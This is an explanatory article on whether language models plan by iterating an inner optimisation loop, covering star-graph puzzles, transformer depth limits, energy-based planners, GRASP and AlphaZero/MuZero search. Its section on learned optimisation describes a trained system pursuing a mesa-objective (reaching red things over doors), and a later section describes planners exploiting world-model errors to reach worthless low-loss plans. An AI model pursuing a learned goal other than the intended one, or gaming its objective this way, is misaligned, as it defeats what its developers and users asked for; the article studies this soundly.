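# Can language models plan by iterating an inner optimisation loop? Planning, search and meta-learning

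## What planning, search, optimisation and meta-learning are

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out their later consequences for a goal. A chess program plans when it works through its possible moves and the replies to each, then picks the move with the best outcome. It is harder to tell whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, plan. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nobody wrote a planning procedure into them, yet they write stories and working code that seem to need a plan.

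There are three competing accounts of planning in neural networks. In the first, planning is just repeated computation that continues until some measure of error is low enough, so a network could plan by iterating internally. In the second, planning requires an explicit tree of alternatives. In the third, networks mostly reproduce the results of planning that they learned in training.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns to act for reward. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action takes the system from one state to another. A world model predicts the next state and reward from a given state and action, as Machado describes it in lectures for a University of Alberta course. The model can be a set of written rules or it can be learned. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state is the total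 reward expected from there onwards. If the values are right, the system only needs to look one step ahead to find the best action, which has the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value, because that value already includes the later rewards.

Definitions of planning vary in breadth. Slides by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, used in a 2026 course at McGill University, define it very broadly as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, so planning need not involve a search tree. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use narrower terms in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They define a plan as a sequence of actions from a start state to a goal state, and search, or optimisation, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. Much of the disagreement over whether networks plan comes from switching between the broad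 and narrow senses.

### The star graph, solved three ways

A puzzle from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), designed as a minimal task that requires looking ahead, illustrates the difference. Several branches of equal length run out from a central source node. For example, three branches might have the nodes A1, A2, A3; B1, B2, B3; and C1, C2, C3. The target is the end of one branch, and the task is to name the first node on the path from the source to the target. If the target is B3, the answer is B1.

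Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use a graph of this size to illustrate their experiments on language models. The model receives a list of edges (pairs of connected nodes) in shuffled order, followed by the source and the target. The nodes are labelled with random numbers instead of the letters used above, so the labels don't reveal the branch. The three branches look identical from the source and differ only at the far end. A branch needs at least three nodes to be useful. With two, the answer is the node next to the target, which a model can find by matching patterns in the list, and Xu and colleagues leave that case out.

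In the terms above, the state is the current node, an action is a step along an edge, and the edge list is the world model. A node's value is its distance from the target, so lower values are better.

Tree search starts at the source and explores A1, B1 and C1, then the nodes that follow each of them, until it reaches B3. This takes up to nine nodes. Xu and colleagues distinguish the number of nodes from the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A breadth-first search advances along all branches together, so it needs three sequential steps but has to track three branches at once. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, can need all nine steps in sequence. Working backwards from B3 takes less computation than either, because only one path leads from the end of a branch to the source. It takes three steps and involves no choice between branches.

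A second method estimates every node's distance from the target instead of laying out a route. The target starts at 0, and every other node starts at 4, which is larger than any real distance here and stands for "no route known". The method then sweeps over the graph repeatedly. Each sweep replaces the estimate of every node that has a successor (a next node further from the source) with min(4, 1 + the lowest estimate among its successors). All nodes update at once, using the estimates from the previous sweep. The target stays at 0, and the ends of the other two branches stay at 4.

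Neighbouring estimates disagree when a node's number differs from what this rule would give it. Summing those differences over the graph yields one number for the whole state of the calculation:

| Sweeps done | Source | B1 | B2 | B3 (target) | All nodes on A and C | Summed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
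| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

After three sweeps, the source has the correct distance, 3, and its best neighbour is B1. A fourth sweep would change nothing, so the calculation has reached a fixed point. The summed disagreement is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current answer is, and the procedure loops until that loss is zero. This is planning by the broad definition, because it turns the edge list into a policy. It is also the simplest example of what people mean when they say a network could plan by iterating.

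After two sweeps of the table, the loss is not yet zero, but B1's estimate is 2 and the source's other neighbours have estimates of 4, so comparing them already picks out the correct branch. The goal enters the calculation only through the 0 at B3. If that value were also 4, every estimate would agree with its neighbours from the start, and the loss would be zero even though the table contained no information about where to go.

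The remaining method is recall. A network might have stored the answers to the graphs it saw in training. Stored answers would cover only a small fraction of the possible problems, because even with only ten labels there are about 1.8 million distinct problems of this size, and Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 examples for each size of graph. They also kept the test graphs separate. On branches of four nodes, the results nonetheless looked roughly like recall, as the network continued to fit its training graphs while its accuracy on new ones stayed at the level of random guessing.

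Recall can be much more capable than a lookup table. Training might produce a general function that maps an unfamiliar problem straight to its solution, which researchers call amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, the system compares or improves candidate solutions afresh for each problem, though its behaviour can look the same from the outside.

### The training loss and the inner objective

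"Loss" can refer to two different quantities in this subject. The training loss is used to set the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. For the star graph, Xu and colleagues use the standard training loss for language models, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this average. After training, the weights stay fixed.

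The summed disagreement in the table measures progress on one particular graph at run time, while the weights stay fixed. If a trained network did contain such a loop, the disagreement would be its inner objective. The training loss rewards the right first node, however the network finds it, and has no term for distances or sweeps.

The objective a system is trained on can therefore differ from the objective it learns to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the first the base objective and the second the mesa-objective ("mesa" for below, as the opposite of "meta"). It gives the example of a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in training. If the system learns to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors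 and other red objects, it will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Meta-learning is another way to get improvement with fixed weights. A system is trained on many tasks so that it can itself learn or adapt to a new one. For example, a network might handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle better after seeing a few solved examples in its input. It may do this by running an inner optimisation loop, or by quickly recognising a type of task that training covered. Hubinger and colleagues use the term meta-optimisation for cases where the assigned task is itself to optimise, such as tuning another learning process. They focus instead on cases where training on an ordinary task happens to produce a network that optimises, because optimising helps with that task.

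### Layers, forward passes and the supply of steps

Whether a language model could run the loop in the table depends on how many steps its architecture allows. Essentially all large language models are transformers, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a score for how relevant position *j* is to position *i*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to give position *i* a weighted sum of information from the positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector. In a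 language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

With *L* layers the whole computation is a composition:

layer *L* ( … layer 2 ( layer 1 ( embedded text ) ) … )

The final vector at the last position determines the next token. One run of the network is called a forward pass, and the intermediate vectors are called its activations.

Each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers therefore limits how many steps the calculation can have, however hard the problem is. In the star graph, one layer can in principle carry out one sweep. Attention fetches the estimates of a node's successors, and the feed-forward part picks the lowest, adds 1 and applies the cap of 4. Three sweeps then take three layers, and a branch of two hundred nodes, handled in the same way,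 would take two hundred layers.

Complexity theory makes this limit precise. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect proofs that a transformer with a constant number of layers and realistic numerical precision, if it writes no intermediate steps, can solve only the decision problems that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can solve. These circuits have constant depth, use AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, and grow only polynomially in size with the input. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that, under standard assumptions, such a transformer cannot in general decide directly whether two nodes in a graph are connected.

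The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a network with a few dozen layers solving a graph of ten nodes. The consequence for graphs also depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. And a layer can advance by more than one node. If the network first links each node to the one two places ahead, then four, then eight, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the branch length, so a branch of two hundred nodes takes about eight rounds. Fixed depth limits the number of sequential steps, but how many nodes each step covers depends on the algorithm the network has learned.

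There are three ways to give a model more steps. Designers can build a network with more layers, which adds weights and still leaves the number of steps fixed. They can apply the same block of layers several times before the network gives an output, as in a looped transformer. Or the model can write intermediate tokens, its chain of thought, and read them back. This helps because each new token enters at layer 1, so a result that was available only at the last layer can pass through all the layers again.

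Widening a transformer's layers is a poor substitute for repeating them. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth would probably need width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length to get beyond TC⁰, while repeating layers only logarithmically many times is probably enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a chain of thought of logarithmic length is not enough to get beyond TC⁰ either, whereas one of polynomial length lets a transformer compute everything computable in polynomial time. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention.

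Written steps and repeated layers can partly replace each other. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) contains a construction in which adding loops reduces the number of written steps. All of these results concern what some setting of the weights could compute. Whether training finds that setting is a separate, empirical question.

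### When a network counts as an optimiser

A network that names B1 every time may have run a loop, searched a tree or recalled a pattern, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Most of the literature starts from a definition by Hubinger and colleagues, who call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Their example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does no optimising itself, because its designer did that. Planning algorithms meet the definition, but a table that stores the right output for every input does not, however good its outputs are.

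Tree search fits the definition and pure recall does not. The distance sweeps are harder to classify. They never compare two complete routes, and the procedure doesn't have to compute the summed disagreement, which falls as a by-product of the updates. A strict reader could therefore deny that the sweeps search over an explicit objective. But Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser, and it also improves one candidate step by step without listing alternatives. On that reading the sweeps qualify, provided that the computation actually contains the goal, as it does here with the 0 at B3. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, which makes it hard to judge whether any given network is one.

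Four working tests for an inner optimisation loop follow from the definition. Each has a counterpart in the star graph:

1. A candidate plan is present in the activations. Someone who reads them after one sweep should find a 1 at B2, and after two sweeps a 2 at B1.
2. Some part of the network scores the candidate against a goal. There should be a comparison among A1, B1 and C1 that depends on where the target is.
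3. Successive steps improve the candidate. The disagreement should fall from layer to layer, or from one repetition to the next, as it does in the table.
4. Changing the candidate by intervention changes the behaviour as predicted. Move the 0 from B3 to A3 inside the network, put a 4 in its old place, and leave the input text alone. Three sweeps later the answer should be A1.

The usual tool for the first test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the model isn't planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. Probes also pick up information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence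 that the internal representation both makes the planned word appear and shapes the words before it so that they lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning, which probing can detect, from sites where altering the activations changes what the model writes.

Much of the evidence that people cite for inner planning is that a network does better when given extra steps, which is weaker evidence than any of the four tests provides. Taufeeque and colleagues found this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network solved more levels when it was shown the starting position several times before its first move. They rightly treat this as behavioural evidence and then look for plans inside the network. Extra computation can help for reasons unrelated to planning, such as allowing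 more time to decode a shuffled list of edges. Even when it does help with planning, the improvement doesn't show whether the network is running a tree search or a loop of sweeps, because both get further with more steps.

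## The view that planning is repeated computation until a loss is low

In the star graph, the distance sweeps found the right branch without constructing a complete route. People who think of planning as repeated computation see this as the general case, and a tree of alternatives as one way to organise the computation.

### The argument that no tree is needed

A blunt version of this argument appears in the comments under Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Byrnes had given tree search as an example of a computation that neural networks perform badly. Engineers wrote the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, by hand. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that a network that had to discover the same algorithm in training would run it perhaps a million times less efficiently.

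The commenter who answered Byrnes was apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, since Byrnes later amended the passage and thanked "gwern". Gwern's main point is that a network can achieve what tree search does without running it. He starts from MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model and searches over it. MuZero's designers wrote that any planning algorithm could use the learned model instead of tree search, and they gave the simple alternative of picking the sequence of *k* actions with the highest value.

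Gwern later added evidence from *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, in which Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues altered and removed parts of MuZero across control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. Shallow trees with simple rollouts did as well as more complex methods, except on the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. These results support the claim that elaborate search is often unnecessary, but they support it less for the hardest reasoning tasks, where people most want planning.

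Gwern next argues that a deeper or more recurrent network (one that feeds its own output back in) will keep getting closer to the results of search, with modest extra computation. He treats depth and recurrence as "same thing really, when unrolled", but this is true in only one direction. A recurrent network that runs *k* times is equivalent to a network of *k* layers that all share the same weights, whereas the layers of an ordinary deep network have different weights and need not repeat anything. Gwern expects the deeper network to improve because it approximates the value function better, and that could simply be better recall. His argument therefore supports two of the three accounts, the loop and the learned result, and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

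He also appeals to the brain, which he thinks can't contain a symbolic tree either. In his account, the brain makes one forward sweep for a first impression, then runs repeatedly to think through the game tree. He argues only that the tree need not exist as a data structure, since a system could visit the branches in turn and remember the best one so far.

His last argument is that hand-built symbolic methods learn quickly with little computing power and then reach a ceiling, while generic networks start out worse and eventually overtake them. He adds that an automated search over network designs could probably find the change "add ten more layers", but would probably never find a well-tuned tree search, which is complicated and doesn't work at all if it is only partly correct. Another commenter objected that MuZero plays Go far worse without its tree search.

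Byrnes argues in his post that a fixed number of layers caps how long a transformer can deliberate, whereas people can do better by thinking for longer. When a reader pressed him on this, he conceded that if the transformer had recurrence, "maybe all bets are off". His picture of human planning is also close to the loop view. He suggests that to fit a book into a nearly full bag, a person imposes the constraint that the book ends up inside, then searches among imagined arrangements of book and bag for one that agrees with that constraint and with everything else they know, such as that bags rip. In 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agrees with the post.

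Researchers call this kind of approach planning as probabilistic inference. The planner assumes the goal has been reached and infers which actions most probably led to it. This is closely related to minimising a loss, because the most probable plan is also the one with the lowest −log *p*, where *p* is the plan's probability. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, built a proposal for machine intelligence around a similar loop. The system proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome with a world model, scores that outcome with an objective function and adjusts the actions to lower the score.

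### Planning by gradient descent

The formal version needs a world model, written xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, aₜ), and a cost C on the states and actions that result. The plan is a list of actions, a₁ to aₕ. The planner starts with any plan at all and repeats one update:

new aₜ = aₜ − η × ∂C/∂aₜ

The derivative ∂C/∂aₜ is the rate at which the cost rises as the action aₜ increases, with the other actions held fixed. The step size η scales how far the planner moves the action against this derivative. The planner stops once C falls below a threshold. It uses the same gradient descent that trains a network, but adjusts the actions and keeps the weights fixed.

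A two-step problem is enough to see it work. A point sits at 0 on a line, and two pushes move it to x₂ = a₁ + a₂. The goal is to reach position 1 without too much effort, so the cost is

C = (x₂ − 1)² + 0.1(a₁² + a₂²)

The derivative for each push is 2(x₂ − 1) + 0.2aₜ. When both pushes are 0, it equals −2, so a step size of 0.2 raises both to 0.4. The two pushes stay equal because the loss depends on both in the same way.

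| Updates done | Each push | Final position x₂ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.928 | 0.0482 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.948 | 0.0476 |

Each update removes 84% of the remaining distance to the best plan, which has two pushes of about 0.476. The procedure repeatedly improves a single plan, without listing alternatives or comparing branches.

The example also shows that repeating updates until the loss is low works only if the loss, the threshold and the step size are set well, whether by a person or by training. With a threshold of 0.05, the planner stops after two updates, but with a threshold of 0.04 it never stops, because no plan has a loss below about 0.0476. Even the best plan falls short of the goal, at 0.952, because the loss penalizes effort. With a step size of 0.5, the first update overshoots to position 2, the loss rises from 1 to 1.2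 and then to about 1.44, and every further update makes the plan worse.

The method also needs actions that can change by small amounts. A push of 0.4 can become a push of 0.464, but there is nothing between a knight move and a bishop move, or between one word and another, so the derivative doesn't exist. This is less of a problem for a language model if the loop runs inside the network. The model's outputs are tokens, but its activations are continuous, so it could refine a candidate there before committing to a token. The distance sweeps similarly made a discrete choice among A1, B1 and C1 using numbers that could change gradually.

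### Networks that learn the loss

In the example, a person wrote the loss by hand. Nobody knows how to do that for most tasks, so researchers train a network to compute it. They call the network's output an energy, and a low energy means that the parts of a candidate fit together well.

*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a planner, called LEAP, for discrete actions. LEAP uses a masked language model, a transformer that learns to fill in blanked-out items from the items on both sides, so it can revise any action in light of the later ones. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't go back and change its first five actions if they take an agent too far from the goal.

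They trained the model on recorded sequences of states and actions with some of the actions blanked out, and defined the energy of a whole plan as

E = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | recent history and all the other actions in the plan)

If the model gives an action a probability of 0.9, that action adds about 0.1 to the energy. An action with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a single action that doesn't fit makes the plan's energy noticeably higher.

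The plan starts as a row of blanks. On each iteration, the program picks one or more positions at random, gets the model's probabilities for the actions there given the rest of the plan, and draws a new action for each position from those probabilities. This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, needs no derivative with respect to the actions. Because the draws are random, the energy can rise on a given iteration, but over many iterations the plan tends towards low energy.

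Most of the tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows simple instructions such as going to an object. The model learned from 500 optimal demonstrations in each environment. In an 8×8 room with seven obstacles, LEAP succeeded 95.0% of the time. The best competing method succeeded 81.5% of the time, and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from left to right, succeeded 63.5% of the time. In a 19×19 maze, the success rates were 42.5%, 30.5% and 22.0%, in the same order. In one of the smaller rooms, success kept rising with the number of iterations. Some of that rise may be trivial, since the plan starts blank and a few iterations may not fill it in.

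The stronger evidence comes from tests that changed the problem after training. Chen and colleagues put lethal lava squares in the agent's way and added a second energy that is high for any step into lava. With up to five lava squares, LEAP still reached the goal in 64.5% of trials, against 20.0% for Decision Transformer and 52.0% for implicit Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions and has no such loop. The other two methods also had moves into lava blocked. In another test, two models each had information about only half of the obstacles, and the planner succeeded 83.5% of the time by minimising the sum of their energies. A stored mapping from problems to plans would have no obvious way to do this, because neither model had the information needed for a complete answer.

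The advantage didn't hold when the models trained in a single room and then had to cross a nine-room maze. Implicit Q-learning did slightly better there, at 65.5% against 61.0%, so a method that doesn't refine plans iteratively can also generalise to harder layouts.

It is debatable how much of this counts as planning in the sense of working out consequences, because LEAP doesn't predict the states that its actions would lead to. The part of its input that holds the plan repeats the current state next to each action. Any world model is implicit in the energy, which measures how well a plan matches the demonstrations. LEAP therefore combines two of the accounts. It learns what good plans look like during training, then uses the loop at run time to find one.

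Later designs bring the loop closer to how language models work. Yilun Du, who co-led the LEAP work, had already trained networks in 2022 to score a problem together with a candidate answer, then improved the answer by gradient descent on that score, called an energy. A 2024 successor used a series of energies, from smooth to sharp, so that early steps find roughly the right region and later ones refine the answer. Energy-Based Transformers, introduced in 2025 by Alexi Gladstone and co-workers, apply the idea to predicting the next token. The model starts from a random guess and adjusts it step by step to lower its energy. Equilibrium sequence modelling, a 2025 method for robot planning, has a language model rewrite its own draft plan until another rewrite changes nothing, so the finished plan is a fixed point, like the last row of the distance table.

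In all of these systems, people designed the loop. LEAP's network supplies probabilities, while an ordinary program decides which actions to blank out and when to stop. The results are good evidence that repeatedly improving a candidate plan can solve planning problems, but they provide no evidence that a standard language model, trained only to predict text, has learned to do this across its layers.

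### When the loss is low and the plan is bad

A planner optimises whatever its loss measures, and a learned loss can measure the wrong thing. LEAP's results on four Atari games show a mild form of this problem. In Breakout and Pong, recorded games with low energy tended to have high rewards, and LEAP did well. In Qbert and Seaquest the relationship wasn't obvious, and LEAP scored badly. It got 19.5 in Qbert, where 100 is roughly human performance and a value-learning method got 104.2. LEAP still had the best average of any method, 132.6, but its score of 400.9 in Breakout accounts for most of that. More iterations would be unlikely to help in Qbert, because they would only find plans with still lower energy.

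Errors in the world model are more dangerous, because minimising the loss can steer the plan towards them. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, studied planners that use world models learned from video. They took states far from the goal and moved each one very slightly in the direction that most reduced the loss. From the altered states, the model predicted that doing nothing would reach the goal in a single step, so a worthless plan had a loss of practically zero.

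Image classifiers have the same weakness, since a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a classifier give any label. This happens because a learned model is accurate only near its training data, while the space of possible inputs is vast, and gradient descent efficiently finds inputs where the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues mention the same difficulty in earlier work, where long plans often looked more like adversarial examples than good trajectories.

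This result is a problem for the view that planning is computation until a loss is low. A weak optimiser might return a sensible plan because it misses the flaw that a stronger one finds. Extra computation helps only as far as the loss and the world model can be trusted. The star graph avoids the problem because its world model is an exact list of edges, but few real tasks come with an exact world model.

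### Plans that first move away from the goal

Even with a perfect loss, the loop can get stuck. Psenka and colleagues measured the distance to the goal along successful plans in Push-T, a task where a T-shaped block must be pushed into place, and found that these plans often have to increase the distance before they can reduce it.

If the loss depends only on the final position, a plan that goes around an obstacle and reaches the goal has the lowest possible loss, but it can be hard to find by small improvements. Suppose an agent at (0, 0) wants to reach (2, 0), and a wall crosses its path at x = 1, running from y = −2 to y = 2. The straight plan ends against the wall at (1, 0), at a distance of 1 from the goal. A plan that veers slightly upwards ends at (1, 0.1), slightly further away at a distance of 1.005. Veering further up or down keeps increasing the distance until the agent clears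 the end of the wall, by which point the distance has more than doubled. Gradient descent therefore settles on the plan that runs straight into the wall, and more iterations don't change that.

Psenka and colleagues' remedy, a planner called GRASP, changes what the loop is allowed to adjust. An ordinary gradient planner adjusts only the actions and runs the world model forward through the whole plan to see where they lead. GRASP also treats the states in between as free variables, which it calls virtual states, and minimises the mismatch between neighbours:

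Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

The starting state stays fixed and the last state is set to the goal. This closely resembles the summed disagreement in the star graph, where the goal also enters at one end. In the two-push example, the planner could guess that the midpoint is 0.5, so each push would only have to cover half the distance. The world model can also evaluate all the steps at once.

The looser formulation can let virtual states form a path straight through a wall, so GRASP adds random noise to the states on every round, which can move them off a bad path. The states can also drift into regions where the world model has the flaws described above. GRASP therefore blocks the part of the gradient that would alter a state only to change what the model predicts from it, and adds a term that pulls each predicted state towards the goal.

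This fix has a drawback. Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can both ignore the model's sensitivity to its input states and guarantee that its minima are physically consistent plans. So every 100 rounds, GRASP runs the actions forward from the real starting state and takes some ordinary gradient steps on the final distance to the goal.

They compared GRASP with three other planners in 500 trials at each plan length. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. Plain gradient descent adjusts only the actions. LatCo adjusts states and actions together, without GRASP's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of Push-T trials that succeeded.

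| Plan length | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 4.2 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 26.2 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

GRASP is clearly better at 60 steps, but at 40 steps and below it has no real advantage in success over the cross-entropy method. It was also faster. At 50 steps, its successful plans took a median of 15.2 seconds, against 76.3 for gradient descent and 96.2 for the cross-entropy method. LatCo, which directly minimises the disagreement between neighbours, did worst with a learned world model, although the same approach worked perfectly on the star graph.

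At 40 steps, GRASP depends much more on its periodic forward runs, which check the plan against what the world model predicts from the start, than on the noise meant to help it escape bad plans. Removing only the forward runs cut success from 59.0% to 1.6%. Removing only the noise cut it to 54.8%, a gap small enough to be chance if each setting had 500 trials. Restoring the gradient through the states, with the other parts left in place, cut it to 46.6%.

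These results may overstate how well the planners work, because success is measured with the learned world model, and a plan that exploits an error in the model would count as a success. The planners do try to repeat computation until the loss is low, but on long problems they usually fail to reach a low loss. At 80 steps, the best planner still fails about nine times in ten.

### What the view rules out

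Read loosely, the view rules out almost no planning method. Tree search also repeats a computation, expanding and evaluating nodes until the best plan so far is good enough. If the loss is 1 until a route to the target is found and 0 afterwards, then breadth-first search on the star graph is a loop that runs until the loss is zero, and so is guessing routes at random and checking them. Gwern's argument is loose in the same way. If it allows any planning algorithm, it allows tree search, so finding tree search inside a network wouldn't count against it.

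One way to make the view more specific is to require that the loss depend on the predicted consequences of actions. This excludes a network that spends several layers decoding a shuffled list of a graph's edges, because although its computation repeats and some error falls, it hasn't yet computed where any action leads.

The loss should also guide the changes. In gradient planning, the slope of the loss determines how each action changes next. In the breadth-first search above, the loss only determines when to stop, and the search would visit the same nodes in the same order whatever the target was. This requirement excludes blind search, but not a tree search that uses value estimates to choose which branch to expand. A proof also links one common form of tree search to policy optimisation.

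The remaining difference is in what the system stores while it works. A gradient planner always has one complete plan, even if a bad one, and revises all of it, whereas a tree search has many partial plans and may not have a complete one until late. The distance sweeps and the cross-entropy method are intermediate cases. The sweeps update estimates for all the branches together, and the cross-entropy method refines a population of complete plans.

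Gradient planning and tree search also fail differently. The gradient planner stays stuck at the wall however long it runs. An exhaustive tree search would eventually find the way around, but with three choices at each of 20 steps, it might have to consider about 3.5 billion sequences first. A trained network's activations should therefore show one plan improving from step to step if it contains a gradient planner, or several alternatives side by side if it contains a tree search. Extra steps should also help with different problems in each case.

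## The view that planning needs an explicit search tree

The gradient planner that ran into the wall had no other route to fall back on, whereas a tree search would have had several. People who think planning needs an explicit tree regard this record of alternatives as essential, and they don't think refining a single guess can replace it. They can point to the success of lookahead search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), who introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, note that programs built on it have beaten human world champions at checkers, chess, Go and poker.

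### How AlphaZero and MuZero search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero learns both entirely from games against itself and uses them to guide its search.

The tree starts with the current position as its root. For every move from every position in the tree, the program stores the prior *P*, the number of visits *n* and the average value *Q* of the positions it has reached through that move. It then repeats a four-step round, called a simulation:

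1. Select. Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree. AlphaZero works out the position from the rules of the game, while MuZero uses its learned world model.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on the new position to get its value and the priors of the moves from it.
4. Back up. Return along the path to the root, adding one to each move's visits and averaging the new value into each move's *Q*.

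The score in the first step is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. *Q* favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected, because it shrinks as the move's own visits grow and rises as the other moves receive visits. In MuZero, *c* starts at 1.25 and has risen only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations, the number it runs for each move in board games.

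Suppose a chess player can capture a piece or retreat. The network gives the capture a prior of 0.6 and the retreat 0.4. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, *c* is 1.25, and an unvisited move has a *Q* of 0.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of retreat | Move followed | Value found | Q of capture afterwards | Q of retreat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
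| 2 | 0.975 | 0.5 | Capture | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.707 | Retreat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 0.933 | Retreat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before the first simulation *N* is 0, so the scores are tied, and in this example the tie goes to the capture, which has the higher prior. The network values the resulting position at 0.6. In the second simulation, the capture scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.975, so the search follows it again. That position is already in the tree, so the search goes one move deeper and tries the opponent's most likely reply, which is checkmate. The capture's average drops to 0.3, and the third simulation switches to the retreat.

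A fifth simulation would also follow the retreat, which scores 0.933 against 0.8, and the retreat would then lead by three visits to two. MuZero chooses the move it plays at random, in proportion to the visits, so over hundreds of simulations the better move becomes much more likely to be chosen.

The capture's real value is 0, because a competent opponent will always play the checkmate. Its average is still 0.3 because it includes the network's mistaken first estimate. The search corrects this error gradually, since only more visits to the checkmate will lower the average.

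The name "Monte Carlo tree search" comes from an older version of the third step, in which the program played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. Gwern argued in the LessWrong thread that MuZero doesn't really use Monte Carlo tree search because it has no random playouts, while Schrittwieser and colleagues describe their search as based on it. Either way, MuZero builds a tree of alternatives and chooses among them.

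### What the tree adds

The search can return to a branch it has dropped because the tree keeps that branch's statistics. If the fifth simulation had found a lost position behind the retreat, the retreat's average would have fallen to 0.4, and the sixth simulation would have gone back to the capture, which would have scored 0.859 against the retreat's 0.680. A gradient planner would have to rediscover the earlier plan from scratch.

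The tree also records each result under the branch that produced it. The checkmate lowered the average for the capture but did not change the average for the retreat. A gradient planner has one loss for its whole plan, and the slope of that loss gives no information about a very different plan.

AlphaZero's tree contains only positions that can occur in the game, because the game's rules generate them, though the network may evaluate them inaccurately. GRASP's virtual states, by contrast, could form a path through a wall. MuZero lacks AlphaZero's guarantee. It checks which moves are legal only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of the game.

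Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search with a learned model matched a search that used the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move after training with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. An explicit search tree can work very well, but it still depends on a good world model.

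The most distinctive advantage of this kind of search is that, with unlimited simulations, it is guaranteed to converge on the best policy when there is one agent, and on the value of perfect play in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. This is roughly because, under the selection rule, √N keeps growing while an untried move's own *n* stays fixed. As long as the move's prior isn't zero, its score eventually exceeds the others and the search tries it, so the search can't stay stuck the way the gradient planner did at the wall.

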